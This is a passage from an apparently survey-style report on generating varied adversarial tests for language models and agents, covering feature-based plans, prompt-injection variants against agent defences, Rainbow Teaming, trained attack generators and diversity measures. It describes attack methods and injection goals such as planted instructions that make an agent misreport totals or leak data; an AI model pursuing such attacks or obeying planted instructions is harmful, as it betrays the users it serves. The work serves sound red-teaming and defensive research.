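| 5 | Another person's bill | English | Paid up | 6+ | Phone | 44 |
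| 6 | Another person's bill | Welsh | Behind | 1 | Chat | 52 |

The supplier then turns each row into an instruction. For test 1, it might ask for a single web-chat message in English from a customer who hasn't had a bill yet and wants the company to waive a charge. The generator might write:

"Hi, I moved in last week so I haven't had a bill yet. Can you take off the late-payment charge before it arrives?"

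The assistant passes if it explains the policy and fails if it agrees.

The instruction also has to define any value that the generator could misread. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same group's STELLAR study, gives a template for requests to an in-car assistant. The template defines "slangy" and "implicit", limits each request to 12 words and includes ten examples. The generator turned the values "bar", "Italian", "rating 4" and "polite" into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

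Random draws are the main alternative to a designed plan, and the evidence is mixed on which is better. STELLAR found little difference in its safety tests. In the follow-up, Sorokin and colleagues also tested two assistants that control car functions such as windows and seat heating. On the open-source assistant, tests designed to cover groups of four values found more failures than random draws with all three models, for example 61 against 19 with GPT-4o. But the failures were less varied. In a comparison of equal numbers of failures, those from random draws covered 54% of the failure clusters, compared with 28% for the designed tests. On the other assistant, a BMW prototype, neither method consistently found more failures. A designed plan guarantees that certain groups of values appear together, but not that the failures it finds will be varied.

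### Labels, spare candidates and empty rows

Suppose the supplier's generator gets each of the five requested values right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. All five values will be right in 77% of messages, so only 15 or 16 of the 20 planned tests would match their rows. With three candidates for each row, the chance that none of them matches falls to about 1%. In practice the benefit will be smaller because mistakes cluster. For example, if a generator writes poor Welsh, all three of its Welsh candidates will probably be poor.

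The labeller, who can be a person or another model, should see the message but not the row it came from. Otherwise the labels are likely to repeat the request, and the coverage figure will measure the plan instead of the tests. Software can label some features without judgement, such as the number of turns and the channel. Chang and colleagues use fixed rules to label whether an injected instruction is encoded or split across inputs, and a language model to label features that depend on meaning. A message that doesn't match its row may still be useful for another. For example, if the generator was supposed to ask for a waived charge but asked for a price guarantee, the supplier can relabel the message and use it for a different row.

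*GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for gaps. Its main purpose is to produce training tasks for customer-service agents, but the same method can generate tests. The software keeps a ledger of the policy outcomes that have appeared in the tasks so far. For an airline's agent, these outcomes include allowing a refund for some cancellations and refusing it for others. Each new instruction includes the ledger and gives priority to outcomes with few examples. On airline and retail tasks, GRADUS produced between 1.4 and 2.9 times as many different combinations of policies and outcomes as the comparison methods, whose coverage levelled off as they produced more examples. GRADUS also differs from those methods in how it combines actions and repairs failed tasks, so the ledger may explain only part of the gain.

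Repairing a failed attempt can be better than discarding it. In GRADUS, a task fails its check if, for example, it depends on a booking that doesn't exist or its intended solution breaks a policy. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted in the first round, but 75% and 83% of those that Ping and colleagues recovered in the second and third rounds. A tester who gives up on combinations that fail once will therefore tend to keep the easy ones.

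### AART's adjustable recipes

Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) at Google developed *AART* (AI-assisted red-teaming), an early feature-based method for generating adversarial tests. It uses reusable prompts, called "recipes", that a team can adjust for its own product. A language model first lists possible values for each feature. The developers then remove values they don't need and decide how many tests each remaining one should get. The model combines the values into test prompts, which the developers review.

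The demonstration was about an imaginary writing tool that had users around the world and should not help people do dangerous or illegal things. The three features were policy concepts (such as insurance fraud), task formats (such as a Wikipedia article) and geographic regions. A team with a different policy could replace the list of policy concepts and keep the other two lists, without writing any new tests by hand.

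Radharapu and colleagues compared the 3,269 resulting prompts with four public datasets and with prompts from an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' automated method. They searched each set for keywords from the three lists and divided the number of matches by the number of prompts.

| Feature | AART | Highest of the five other sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy concepts | 0.384 | 0.210 |
| Task formats | 0.148 | 0.013 |
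| Regions | 0.410 | 0.027 |

AART leads clearly on all three, but the comparison favours it because the keywords came from the features AART was set up to vary, while the public datasets had other purposes. The result is good evidence that an existing dataset may not suit a new product. It doesn't show that AART's prompts are more diverse in other respects, or that they make models fail more often.

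The prompts were also uneven. Five regions, including Mexico and Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of all region matches. How-to guides made up 5% of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. The developers had deliberately skipped trimming the lists and setting quotas. The recipe also left the generator some freedom to pick formats and regions that suited each concept, so its own preferences again influenced the prompts. A plan like the supplier's, which specifies exactly one value for each feature, gives those preferences less influence.

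### Requested values that go missing

A manual check of 120 AART prompts found the requested concept in 99.2%, the region in 96.7% and a sensible use of a task format in 85.0%. Many prompts without a proper format asked how to do something when they should have asked for an article or a speech about it. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that teams can check coverage without relabelling the prompts, because AART records the requested values alongside each one. Relying on those values would overstate the coverage of formats, since 15% of the sample had no usable format.

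Keyword searches have the opposite problem. They miss prompts that have the feature but don't contain the keyword, so a labeller has to read for meaning. For example, a prompt that asks for a poem doesn't match the keyword "poems", and one set in Rome doesn't match "Southern Europe".

Other studies report similar error rates. Two experts who reviewed 50 of Sorokin and colleagues' in-car requests judged 93.5% valid on average, and the best generator for the car-control tests reached 96%. The researchers acknowledge that some requests still don't reflect the intended values. *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026) reports valid attribute values in 96.5% of 2,000 generated shop listings, but the generator changed only one attribute at a time. The supplier asks for five values at once, so it will probably get more mistakes.

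Some requests fail because they combine features that make little sense together, such as being both polite and very bossy. Sorokin and colleagues' rules can remove such combinations before the generator receives its instructions. GRADUS leaves more of this to the language model, which can decline to extend a task in an unrealistic way.

Letting the generator decline requests is convenient but risky in adversarial testing, because it might refuse combinations that are odd but possible, such as test 1 in the supplier's plan. The supplier should record each refusal and have a person decide whether the combination is impossible. If the combination is possible but the generator can't write it, it should still count as untested.

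### Changing the features of existing tests

Testers can also start with an existing test and change only some of its features. Chang and colleagues did this to see whether some of the less common values in their list of prompt injection features mattered in practice. They took all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. Then they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra to rewrite each case so that it had three requested properties:

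- The injected instruction applies only if a stated condition is met.
- It concerns the same subject as the user's task.
- It changes the content of the agent's work, but not which actions the agent takes.

For example, an instruction planted in an invoice might make the agent report the wrong total, but only if the user asks about payment.

The software first checked that the system could support the requested values. The generator could then change the planted instruction and the user's task, while keeping the rest of the case the same where possible. The researchers' automatic labeller then checked each variant, accepting 35 of the 40 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

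None of the original attacks succeeded against the target model, GPT-5.6-Luna, but 7 of the 40 variants (17.5%) did. Results on the variants also differed between defences that would have looked equally secure on the original attacks, which all failed against every defence.

| Setup | Successful variants | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted data | 2.5% | 27.5% |
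| PromptArmor, which finds and deletes injected instructions | 7.5% | 90% |
| A DeBERTa classifier, which detects injected instructions | 7.5% | 40% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task | 20% | – |

PromptArmor and the classifier had the same attack success rate, but the agent was far more useful with PromptArmor. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, but the agent completed barely a quarter of its tasks with it. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON, which is only one case more than with no defence, so this isn't evidence that MELON makes an agent less safe.

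With only 40 pairs, the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction is fairly clear. Without a defence, the outcome changed in seven pairs, each time from a failed attack to a successful one. If the rewriting had made no difference, the chance of all seven changes going the same way would be 1 in 64.

But the choice of target model exaggerates the contrast. Chang and colleagues picked GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted every original attack and completed every task. A model chosen for a perfect score on one set of tests will tend to do worse on the next, whatever features the new tests have. This selection effect can't explain the whole contrast, because SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, also went from 0% to 17.5%.

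It is also unclear which of the three properties mattered, because every variant had all three. The researchers had no control group of variants that changed only the wording. New wording alone might have helped, especially if the models had been trained on AgentDojo's attacks. A tester could separate these effects by writing one set of variants for each property and another that changes only the wording.

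### Asking for a different test each time

Even with fixed feature values, a generator can repeatedly write nearly the same message. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including earlier tests in the generator's instructions. The method is for testing AI agents, which can often cause the same harm through different sequences of tool calls.

SIRAJ gives the generator a broad category of risk, such as leaking private information, along with a description of the agent's tools. The generator lists specific harmful outcomes, such as revealing a password, and then writes tests for each outcome one at a time. Each new test must differ from the earlier ones in its sequence of tool calls or in whether the danger comes from something the agent reads. For instance, the agent could reveal the password in an email or in a public post, and the request could come from the user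 or from a malicious website.

The researchers tried this on 16 simulated agents with four risk categories each. For each agent and category, the generator listed six outcomes and wrote five tests per outcome, making 30 tests. The table gives the average number of different tool-call sequences per agent and category.

| Method | Different sequences |
| --- | --- |
| An existing fixed benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench | 5.8 |
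| 30 tests written independently | 15.6 |
| Outcomes first, then independent tests | 18.3 |
| SIRAJ: outcomes first, then tests that take account of earlier ones | 28.4 |

Listing outcomes first added fewer than three sequences, while including earlier tests added about ten. The comparison with the benchmark overstates SIRAJ's advantage, because SIRAJ had 1,920 tests in total and the benchmark had only 429. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6.

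These figures count the sequences that the tests were meant to produce, not what the agents did. In a check with one agent model, the agent completed 63.5% of the expected sequences. Tests for different sequences can also have very similar wording, which this count would not reveal.

Listing six outcomes did not increase the variety of outcomes either, because the 30 independent tests already contained 6.68 different ones on average. SIRAJ produces more variety only when testers request more than six outcomes, and the number of different outcomes kept rising as the researchers requested up to 15. They report a gain of about 2.5 times, but even 15 different outcomes would be only 2.2 times the independent tests' average.

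In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) generated tests for deception and similar behaviour without showing the generator any earlier scenarios, because they expected it would otherwise produce minor variations on them. A separate critic compares each draft with all approved scenarios and sends it back for revision if it is too similar. The critic also checks for repeated plots, such as someone having switched off the monitoring. Two scenarios with that plot could have quite different embeddings if one were set in a bank and the other in a laboratory. When a draft fails, the software can suggest a setting that no scenario has used yet.

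SIRAJ's results suggest that earlier examples can help if the instruction specifies how the next test must differ. With a vaguer request for "something new", Kumarage and colleagues may well be right. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for generating alignment training scenarios, includes earlier outputs and specifies which factors to vary, such as what a person knows and who relies on them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes sets of 30 scenarios about people seeking support, with a stricter rule that no two in a set may share both an occupation and a cultural background. The supplier could similarly give each customer in a row a different reason for asking, without adding reasons to its pairwise plan.

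### What Synthline's remedies achieved

Synthline is a tool that generates software requirements (short statements of what a program should do) to train classifiers. Users choose features such as the level of detail, source and format, and the tool writes texts for every valid combination. In earlier work, its developers found that these texts were still less diverse than real requirements. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (June 2025), El-Hajjami and Salinesi concluded that controlling features was not enough and tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

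One remedy was to ask for 20 texts in a single prompt instead of one, so that earlier texts in the answer can influence later ones. Repetition of three-word phrases and average similarity in meaning each fell by about a quarter. The texts also became better training data, raising F1 scores on four classification tasks by between 6 and 43.8 percentage points. The F1 score combines how often a classifier's positive answers are right with how many real cases it finds. The method also needs fewer requests to the model, though a badly formatted answer can spoil a whole batch.

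The other remedy, PACE, rewrote the prompt automatically before the main generation. One model wrote sample texts, software measured the average distance between their embeddings, and a second model suggested changes to the prompt. After three rounds, Synthline used the prompt with the highest score. This reduced repeated phrases further, by as much as 19% compared with asking for 20 texts alone. But similarity in meaning, which PACE was supposed to reduce, barely changed, and on two tasks it rose slightly. Evidently, a prompt that gives a varied small batch doesn't necessarily make the whole set more varied.

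PACE's effects on the classifiers were just as uneven. F1 rose by 32.5 points for separating functional requirements from others and by 1.9 for identifying quality requirements, but fell by 4.5 points for security requirements and by 7.8 for defects. El-Hajjami and Salinesi conclude that diversity should not be the only goal when optimising a prompt.

The study measured these improvements against other generated texts, so they don't show that the gap with real data closed. It also didn't involve adversarial tests, and a text that is useful for training a classifier may not be good at exposing failures. Still, the first remedy is simple enough for the supplier to try. It could ask for 20 messages for each row of its plan, label them all, and keep a few that differ in more than their wording.

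## Searching and training for varied tests

A plan built from a feature list fixes every test before anyone has seen the target model's answers. The energy supplier's grid has one test for Welsh customers who fear disconnection, whether the assistant handles them perfectly or fails them every time. Testers can also use the results to choose what to test next. A search repeatedly revises the most successful tests so far without changing the generator, while training changes the generator itself. Rewarding only success makes the tests from both methods less varied, so the designers of these methods make the search keep varied tests or the training reward variety.

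### One winner per cell

Quality-diversity search begins with a feature list. It sets up an archive, a table with one cell for each combination of feature values, and looks for the best test for every cell. MAP-Elites, the version that researchers have adapted for language models, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored test at random.
2. Change it into a candidate for some cell of the archive.
3. Run the candidate on the target model and score the result.
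4. Store the candidate if its cell is empty or if it beats the test already there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the supplier makes a small archive from three request types and three conversation lengths. A test's score is the share of ten attempts in which the assistant gives in. The search starts with four tests:

| Request type | 1 turn | 2–5 turns | 6+ turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waived charge | 0.1 | – | 0.3 |
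| Price guarantee | 0.0 | – | – |
| Backdated tariff | – | 0.4 | – |

Four of the nine cells are full, so the filled share is 44%. The total quality, or QD-score, is the sum of the scores, here 0.8. The next four rounds might go like this:

| Stored test | Candidate's cell | Candidate's score | Score to beat | Result | Cells filled | Total quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waived charge, 6+ | Backdated tariff, 6+ | 0.6 | Empty cell | Stored | 5 | 1.4 |
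| Backdated tariff, 2–5 | Waived charge, 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Replaces old test | 5 | 1.5 |
| Backdated tariff, 6+ | Backdated tariff, 2–5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Discarded | 5 | 1.5 |
| Backdated tariff, 2–5 | Price guarantee, 2–5 | 0.1 | Empty cell | Stored | 6 | 1.6 |

The search discards the third candidate, although it scores higher than two of the stored tests. It keeps the one-turn price guarantee, which scores zero, because no candidate has beaten it in its own cell. A search that kept the highest-scoring tests regardless of cell would drop the price guarantee and might soon hold only tests about backdated tariffs.

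The filled share counts a cell as full even if its test never succeeds, so it measures what the supplier has tried, not where the assistant is weak. Total quality depends on the assistant as well as the tests, so it would fall if the supplier fixed a weakness. The finished archive keeps only the best test for each cell and counts all cells equally, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant fails real customers.

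### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of search to adversarial inputs for language models. Its main archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. In each round, the software picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells where the current prompt does badly. A language model then rewrites the stored prompt twice, once to fit the cell's category and once to fit its style.

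A judge model compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in the cell. The judge votes several times, with the two answers in different orders. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every new prompt from scratch and one that reworked prompts only within their own cells. Prompts that succeed in one cell therefore seem to be useful starting points for others.

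The clearest figures come from a harmless version that looked for trivia questions a model would answer wrongly. Reworking stored questions filled 97% of the grid's cells with an average quality of 0.91, while writing questions from scratch filled 90% with an average quality of 0.79 and more repeated wording. Most of the coverage evidently came from the grid, and reworking mainly improved the quality of the questions.

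Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which reworks prompts for one goal at a time. Both methods used the same rewriting model and targeted 100 harmful behaviours. According to the classifier Llama Guard, PAIR's 2,000 prompts produced 14 successes across 11 behaviours, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 produced 66 across 41. Under a stricter classifier, the counts fell to one success for PAIR and eight for Rainbow Teaming, so the ranking held but the number of apparent weaknesses depended heavily on the classifier.

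A full archive can still contain nearly the same prompt in every cell because the categories overlap. A request about fraud, for example, might also pass as criminal planning. Rainbow Teaming therefore discards the roughly 24% of candidates that share too much wording with the prompt they came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures similarity between prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, an increase that the share of filled cells alone would not have revealed.

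The method also stores each candidate in the cell the rewriting model was asked to target, without checking that the candidate belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues left out a classifier for this step because classifiers make mistakes. As with AART's recorded feature values, the archive's coverage therefore partly reflects what the model was asked to produce.

An archive is also specific to its target. Prompts kept about half their success rate on average when the researchers tried them on other models, but this varied widely. Prompts found against Vicuna succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral, while those found against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2.

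A final experiment shows why a search is worth repeating after retraining. The researchers trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on three others. The prompts' success rate on those three fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded.

### Keeping more than one test per cell

Replacing the old winner throws away tests that might still be useful. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell keep every prompt that scores above a threshold. The score is the probability a judge model assigns to the label "unsafe", so the software can evaluate up to 20 candidates per round without comparing each with every stored prompt.

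Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for the researchers' own run of Rainbow Teaming. The paper's abstract reports this figure with success rates of 95.55% for RainbowPlus and 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but the 95.55% was measured on a reduced archive that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The full collection succeeded 87.39% of the time on the same dataset.

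Variety may not have grown a hundredfold along with the number of prompts. Dang and colleagues measured diversity as one minus self-BLEU, counting only single words, and got 0.84 for both methods. They measured only the reduced archive because the full one would have taken too much computation. The other prompts, roughly 100 for every one in the reduced archive, could be new ideas or light rewordings.

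Some of the gain in success may also come from extra attempts. The reduced archive has the advantage of containing the best of about 100 prompts per cell, which a one-prompt archive lacked. On Google's Gemma 2, RainbowPlus ran for 8.4 hours on average and Rainbow Teaming for 1.2. On two other models, however, RainbowPlus was faster and more successful, so extra running time can't explain all of the gain.

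In a separate benchmark, RainbowPlus also had little success against one newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It succeeded on only 6.0% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 81.1% across twelve models. A rival method reached 20.5% against GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues suggest that a period of practice before the test might have helped RainbowPlus.

### Rewards for being different

A trained generator has no cells to protect its less successful tests, so developers have to put variety into the reward. The simplest approach adds a bonus for novelty:

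reward = success + *w* × novelty,

where novelty is the distance from earlier tests and *w* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the supplier's generator can write three messages: a near-copy of an earlier success, a new approach that works half the time, and a cake recipe.

| Message | Success | Novelty | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.6 | Reward at *w* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
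| Near-copy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New approach | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Cake recipe | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the novelty bonus is small, the generator still does best by copying a successful test, but if the bonus is too large, a new but useless message scores higher than a successful copy. Multiplying success by novelty would give the useless message a score of zero, but the generator would then learn very little until its first success.

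How the supplier defines "different" matters as much as the size of the bonus. If the supplier rewards distance between whole messages, the generator can get the bonus by changing the topic from tariffs to disconnection while using the same trick every time.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards*. As OpenAI describes the work, a capable model first generates specific goals within a broad kind of failure, and more capable models can also help judge success and diversity. A separate generator learns to pursue those goals. It makes several attempts in a row, and the reward favours successes whose tactics differ from its past attempts.

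The list of goals therefore sets the range of subjects, and the reward encourages the generator to vary its tactics on each one. A poor list would leave gaps however inventive the tactics were. OpenAI's later paper on GPT-Red groups this work with earlier methods that trained on narrow goals in few environments.

### Sampling in proportion to success

Another option is to stop asking the generator for the best test. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each test with a probability proportional to its reward:

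π(*y*) = *R*(*y*) / *Z*,

where π(*y*) is the probability of writing test *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward and *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible tests.

Suppose again that the assistant gives in to 10% of requests for a backdated tariff and 5% of each of the other four request types, and that each type has the same number of possible messages. A perfect GFlowNet would devote 10/(10 + 4 × 5), or one-third, of its messages to backdated tariffs and one-sixth to each other type. The Vendi score, counting only differences between types, would be 4.76 out of 5. A generator that keeps imitating its own successes would reach the same shares after one round, but with more rounds backdated tariffs would grow to nearly all of its messages.

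However, proportional sampling gives uneven samples when the rewards are uneven. Some versions raise the reward to a power to favour successful tests. With a power of ten, a test with twice the reward of another is 1,024 times as likely to be sampled, and backdated tariffs would again make up 99.6% of the messages.

The practical difficulty is *Z*. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible messages, so the standard method, trajectory balance, estimates *Z* while it trains the generator. For each test it tries to reduce

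(log *Z* + log π(*y*) − log *R*(*y*))².

A bad estimate of *Z* distorts every update. According to Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, this instability can make the generator collapse onto a narrow group of high-reward tests, the very problem that GFlowNets are meant to avoid. Their alternative compares two tests at a time:

[log(π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂)) − log(*R*(*y*₁)/*R*(*y*₂))]².

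*Z* cancels out. If the generator writes the first test four times as often as the second, but the first test's reward is only twice as high, the loss is (ln 4 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.48, and training shifts probability towards the second. The loss is zero for every pair only when the generator samples tests in proportion to their reward, so the ideal result is the same as for the standard method.

Stable-GFlowNet also ignores pairs of tests with very similar rewards, since the difference may come from chance variation in the target's replies. It gives no reward to tests whose least likely words are too improbable, because the toxicity classifier may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there is far more possible gibberish than sensible text.

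Kwon and colleagues trained a small Qwen 2.5 generator against another small Qwen 2.5 model and drew 1,024 attacks from each method. They grouped the successful attacks by similarity and counted each group as one "unique attack". The table gives averages over three trials, with the number of successes calculated from the success rates.

| Method | Success rate | Successes | Unique attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
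| Reinforcement learning for success | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained earlier on other targets | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

The standard GFlowNet collapsed to about 18 kinds of attack, even though its objective should have kept them varied. The novelty bonus did even worse, adding roughly one kind of attack while losing more than half the successes. These results come from one implementation on small models, but they show that adding a diversity term doesn't guarantee diversity.

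The count of unique attacks also depends on how often attacks succeed. Jailbreak-R1's 75 successes formed 75 groups, so all were distinct by this measure, and it could have scored higher only by succeeding more often. A low count could therefore reflect few successes or little variety, as with Hu and colleagues' topic count.

The comparison between 18 and 134 gives the new pairwise method too much credit. In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues changed the reward for both versions:

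| Reward | Standard GFlowNet | Pairwise GFlowNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success alone | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | 14 | 20 |
| Limit on the improbability of the whole test | 65 | 78 |
| Check on the least likely words | 67 | 108 |

When trained for success alone, both versions learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. Replacing the usual penalty with the check on unlikely words raised the standard method's count of unique attacks from 14 to 67. With that check, pairwise comparison raised the count to 108, and ignoring similar rewards raised it to 121. Preventing nonsense without keeping the generator close to its starting point therefore mattered at least as much as removing *Z*.

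The researchers also tested breadth without counting groups. They trained one copy of the target to refuse the standard GFlowNet's attacks and another to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the first copy, while the standard GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against the second. This is good evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered most of what the standard ones did, and more.

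Stable-GFlowNet's lead was smaller on other targets than on the small model where it had found a broad range of attacks. Against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, its attacks fell into 90 unique groups, compared with 78 for prompting a model with examples. Against Gemma 3, Stable-GFlowNet produced 35 groups and Rainbow Teaming 31.

### An archive inside the training

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined the archive with a GFlowNet. Their system, QDRT, asks the generator for a particular risk category and attack style, then multiplies three estimates:

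reward = P(requested category) × P(requested style) × P(unsafe answer).

An attack that fits its requested cell with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and succeeds half the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If its chance of belonging to the requested category is only 0.05 instead of 0.9, it scores 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036 even with a 90% success rate. The generator therefore can't make up for missing the requested cell by succeeding in an easier one.

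QDRT trains several generators and gives each a different group of styles, which it reassigns based on what each generator tends to write. It also stores past attacks by cell, keeps several in each cell, and reuses them in training. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, it has models label the attacks before storing them.

The generators were versions of GPT-2, and their three main targets had seven to nine billion parameters. In this table, the "examples only" generator was trained on labelled examples without reinforcement learning.

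| Method | Filled share: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 | Total quality: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 75%, 83%, 82% | 64.0, 66.3, 101.1 |
| Rewarding success, with a drift penalty | 58%, 60%, 66% | 64.4, 68.9, 80.3 |
| GFlowNet | 81%, 75%, 79% | 89.0, 73.4, 97.3 |
| QDRT | 97%, 99%, 97% | 101.3, 95.2, 129.6 |

Wang, Xue and colleagues report that QDRT improves total quality by 22.13% and coverage by 19.33% over the best earlier method, the GFlowNet. These figures are average differences in points. The relative improvements are both about 25%.

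QDRT had an advantage in this test because the researchers scored it on the same grid it had learned to fill, while the plain GFlowNet received no reward for reaching new cells. The table therefore shows that QDRT fills the grid well, but it can't show whether the attacks vary in ways the grid doesn't measure.

The examples-only generator is perhaps the most useful comparison for a tester with a small budget. It covered about as many cells as the GFlowNet because it had learned to write for a requested category and style. Further training improved success more than it improved basic coverage.

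### Many opponents

OpenAI's GPT-Red relies less on measuring variety than on varying the attack scenarios its generator faces. Each training round draws a task, a target model, a place for the attack (such as part of a web page, an email or a file) and a goal (such as making the agent leak simulated private data). According to OpenAI, the target models learn at the same time, earning rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

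In this arrangement, an attack stops earning a reward once the targets learn to resist it, so the generator has to find another. In controlled runs, OpenAI saw the generator's success rate dip when a target learned to block its current strategy, then recover as the generator found a new one. Later versions of the generator also remained good at attacking earlier targets, so it wasn't just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

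The collapses in OpenAI's single-target runs and in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments show that a changing opponent is not enough to keep attacks varied, so OpenAI also trains GPT-Red against many different targets. The rewards OpenAI describes have no separate term for variety.

In a copy of a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to try attacks on the target and revise them based on the results. When the ordinary model GPT-5.5 could do the same, it went from roughly human performance to much better.

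One trick might work in most scenarios, so an attacker could succeed in 84% of them without varied tactics. OpenAI gives no diversity score, so a tester can't tell how many different weaknesses the successful attacks exploit.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns, and requests that break content policies, and that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. In training for prompt injections, the generator can alter only one tool response or one set of files, so it gets little practice at splitting an attack across several responses, which is one of the less common values in Chang and colleagues' audit.

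These gaps can carry over to the evaluation. Five of the six direct prompt injection benchmarks that OpenAI used to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 consist of new attacks by GPT-Red. They are good tests of whether the new model resists GPT-Red, but they probably leave out the kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't find.

### A near-zero diversity score

One large comparison appears to contradict the claim that archive searches produce varied tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, built a common framework for 37 attack methods and ran many of them against 20 models. On GPT-5.2, they report a diversity below 0.001 for Rainbow Teaming and describe its prompts as virtually identical across different queries. Other researchers who ran the method got very different results:

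| Measured by | Target | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Self-BLEU of 100 prompts | 0.42 |
| Dang and colleagues | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | One minus single-word self-BLEU | 0.83–0.85 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Groups among about 677 successes | 33 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Mean distance between successful prompts | Below 0.001 |

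The gap is too large to result only from the use of different measures. A mean cosine distance below 0.001 means that the embeddings are nearly identical. Even CipherChat, which puts every request through a cipher, scored 0.055 in the same comparison. A set whose wording varied as much as that of the first two sets in the table would not normally score so close to zero.

A better explanation is that Rainbow Teaming probably had only one successful prompt against GPT-5.2. Its success rate was 0.5%, and every success rate in the paper's tables is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 queries per method. The formula for mean distance divides by *n*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of successful prompts. With one prompt, this gives zero divided by zero. Software might well report that as zero, but the value would contain no information about diversity.

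But the published figures don't quite fit this explanation. The image-based method HADES has a diversity of 0.604 on GPT-5.2 but a success rate of 0.0%, and the stated formula can't produce a score without successes. Wang, Chen and colleagues may have used all the prompts, or prompts from a different run, for at least some methods. If they used all of Rainbow Teaming's prompts, the near-identity would be real.

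In that case the implementation would be the most likely cause. The original method fills an archive, while OpenRT gives each attack a harmful query and takes one adversarial prompt back. If the framework built an archive and returned the same best prompt for every query, the prompts would be nearly identical. OpenRT's overview also classifies Rainbow Teaming as a multi-turn method, although the original tests single prompts. This suggests that the two versions may differ in more than their target, though it doesn't prove an error.

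Fixed queries alone don't force the method to repeat itself. When Samvelyan and colleagues adapted it to 100 specified behaviours, its prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.51. The other near-zero scores are also inconclusive. JOOD and CS-DJ both scored below 0.001 with far more than one success, but they put much of the attack in an image, so their text could stay the same while the images changed.

The most likely explanation is therefore a problem with the score or with OpenRT's version of the method. A simple check would be to calculate the score on a target where the same implementation often succeeds, such as Tencent's Hunyuan A13B, where its 96.5% success rate would supply about 193 prompts. The paper gives diversity scores only for GPT-5.2.

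High diversity scores in this comparison also need careful interpretation. EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs, scored 0.820 for diversity with a 99% success rate on GPT-5.2, so attacks can evidently be both varied and successful. But the prompts were written for many different queries, and some of the distance between them comes from their different subjects. A generator that used one tactic for every query could still get a fairly high score. Comparing several attacks on the same query, as Tava did, avoids this problem.

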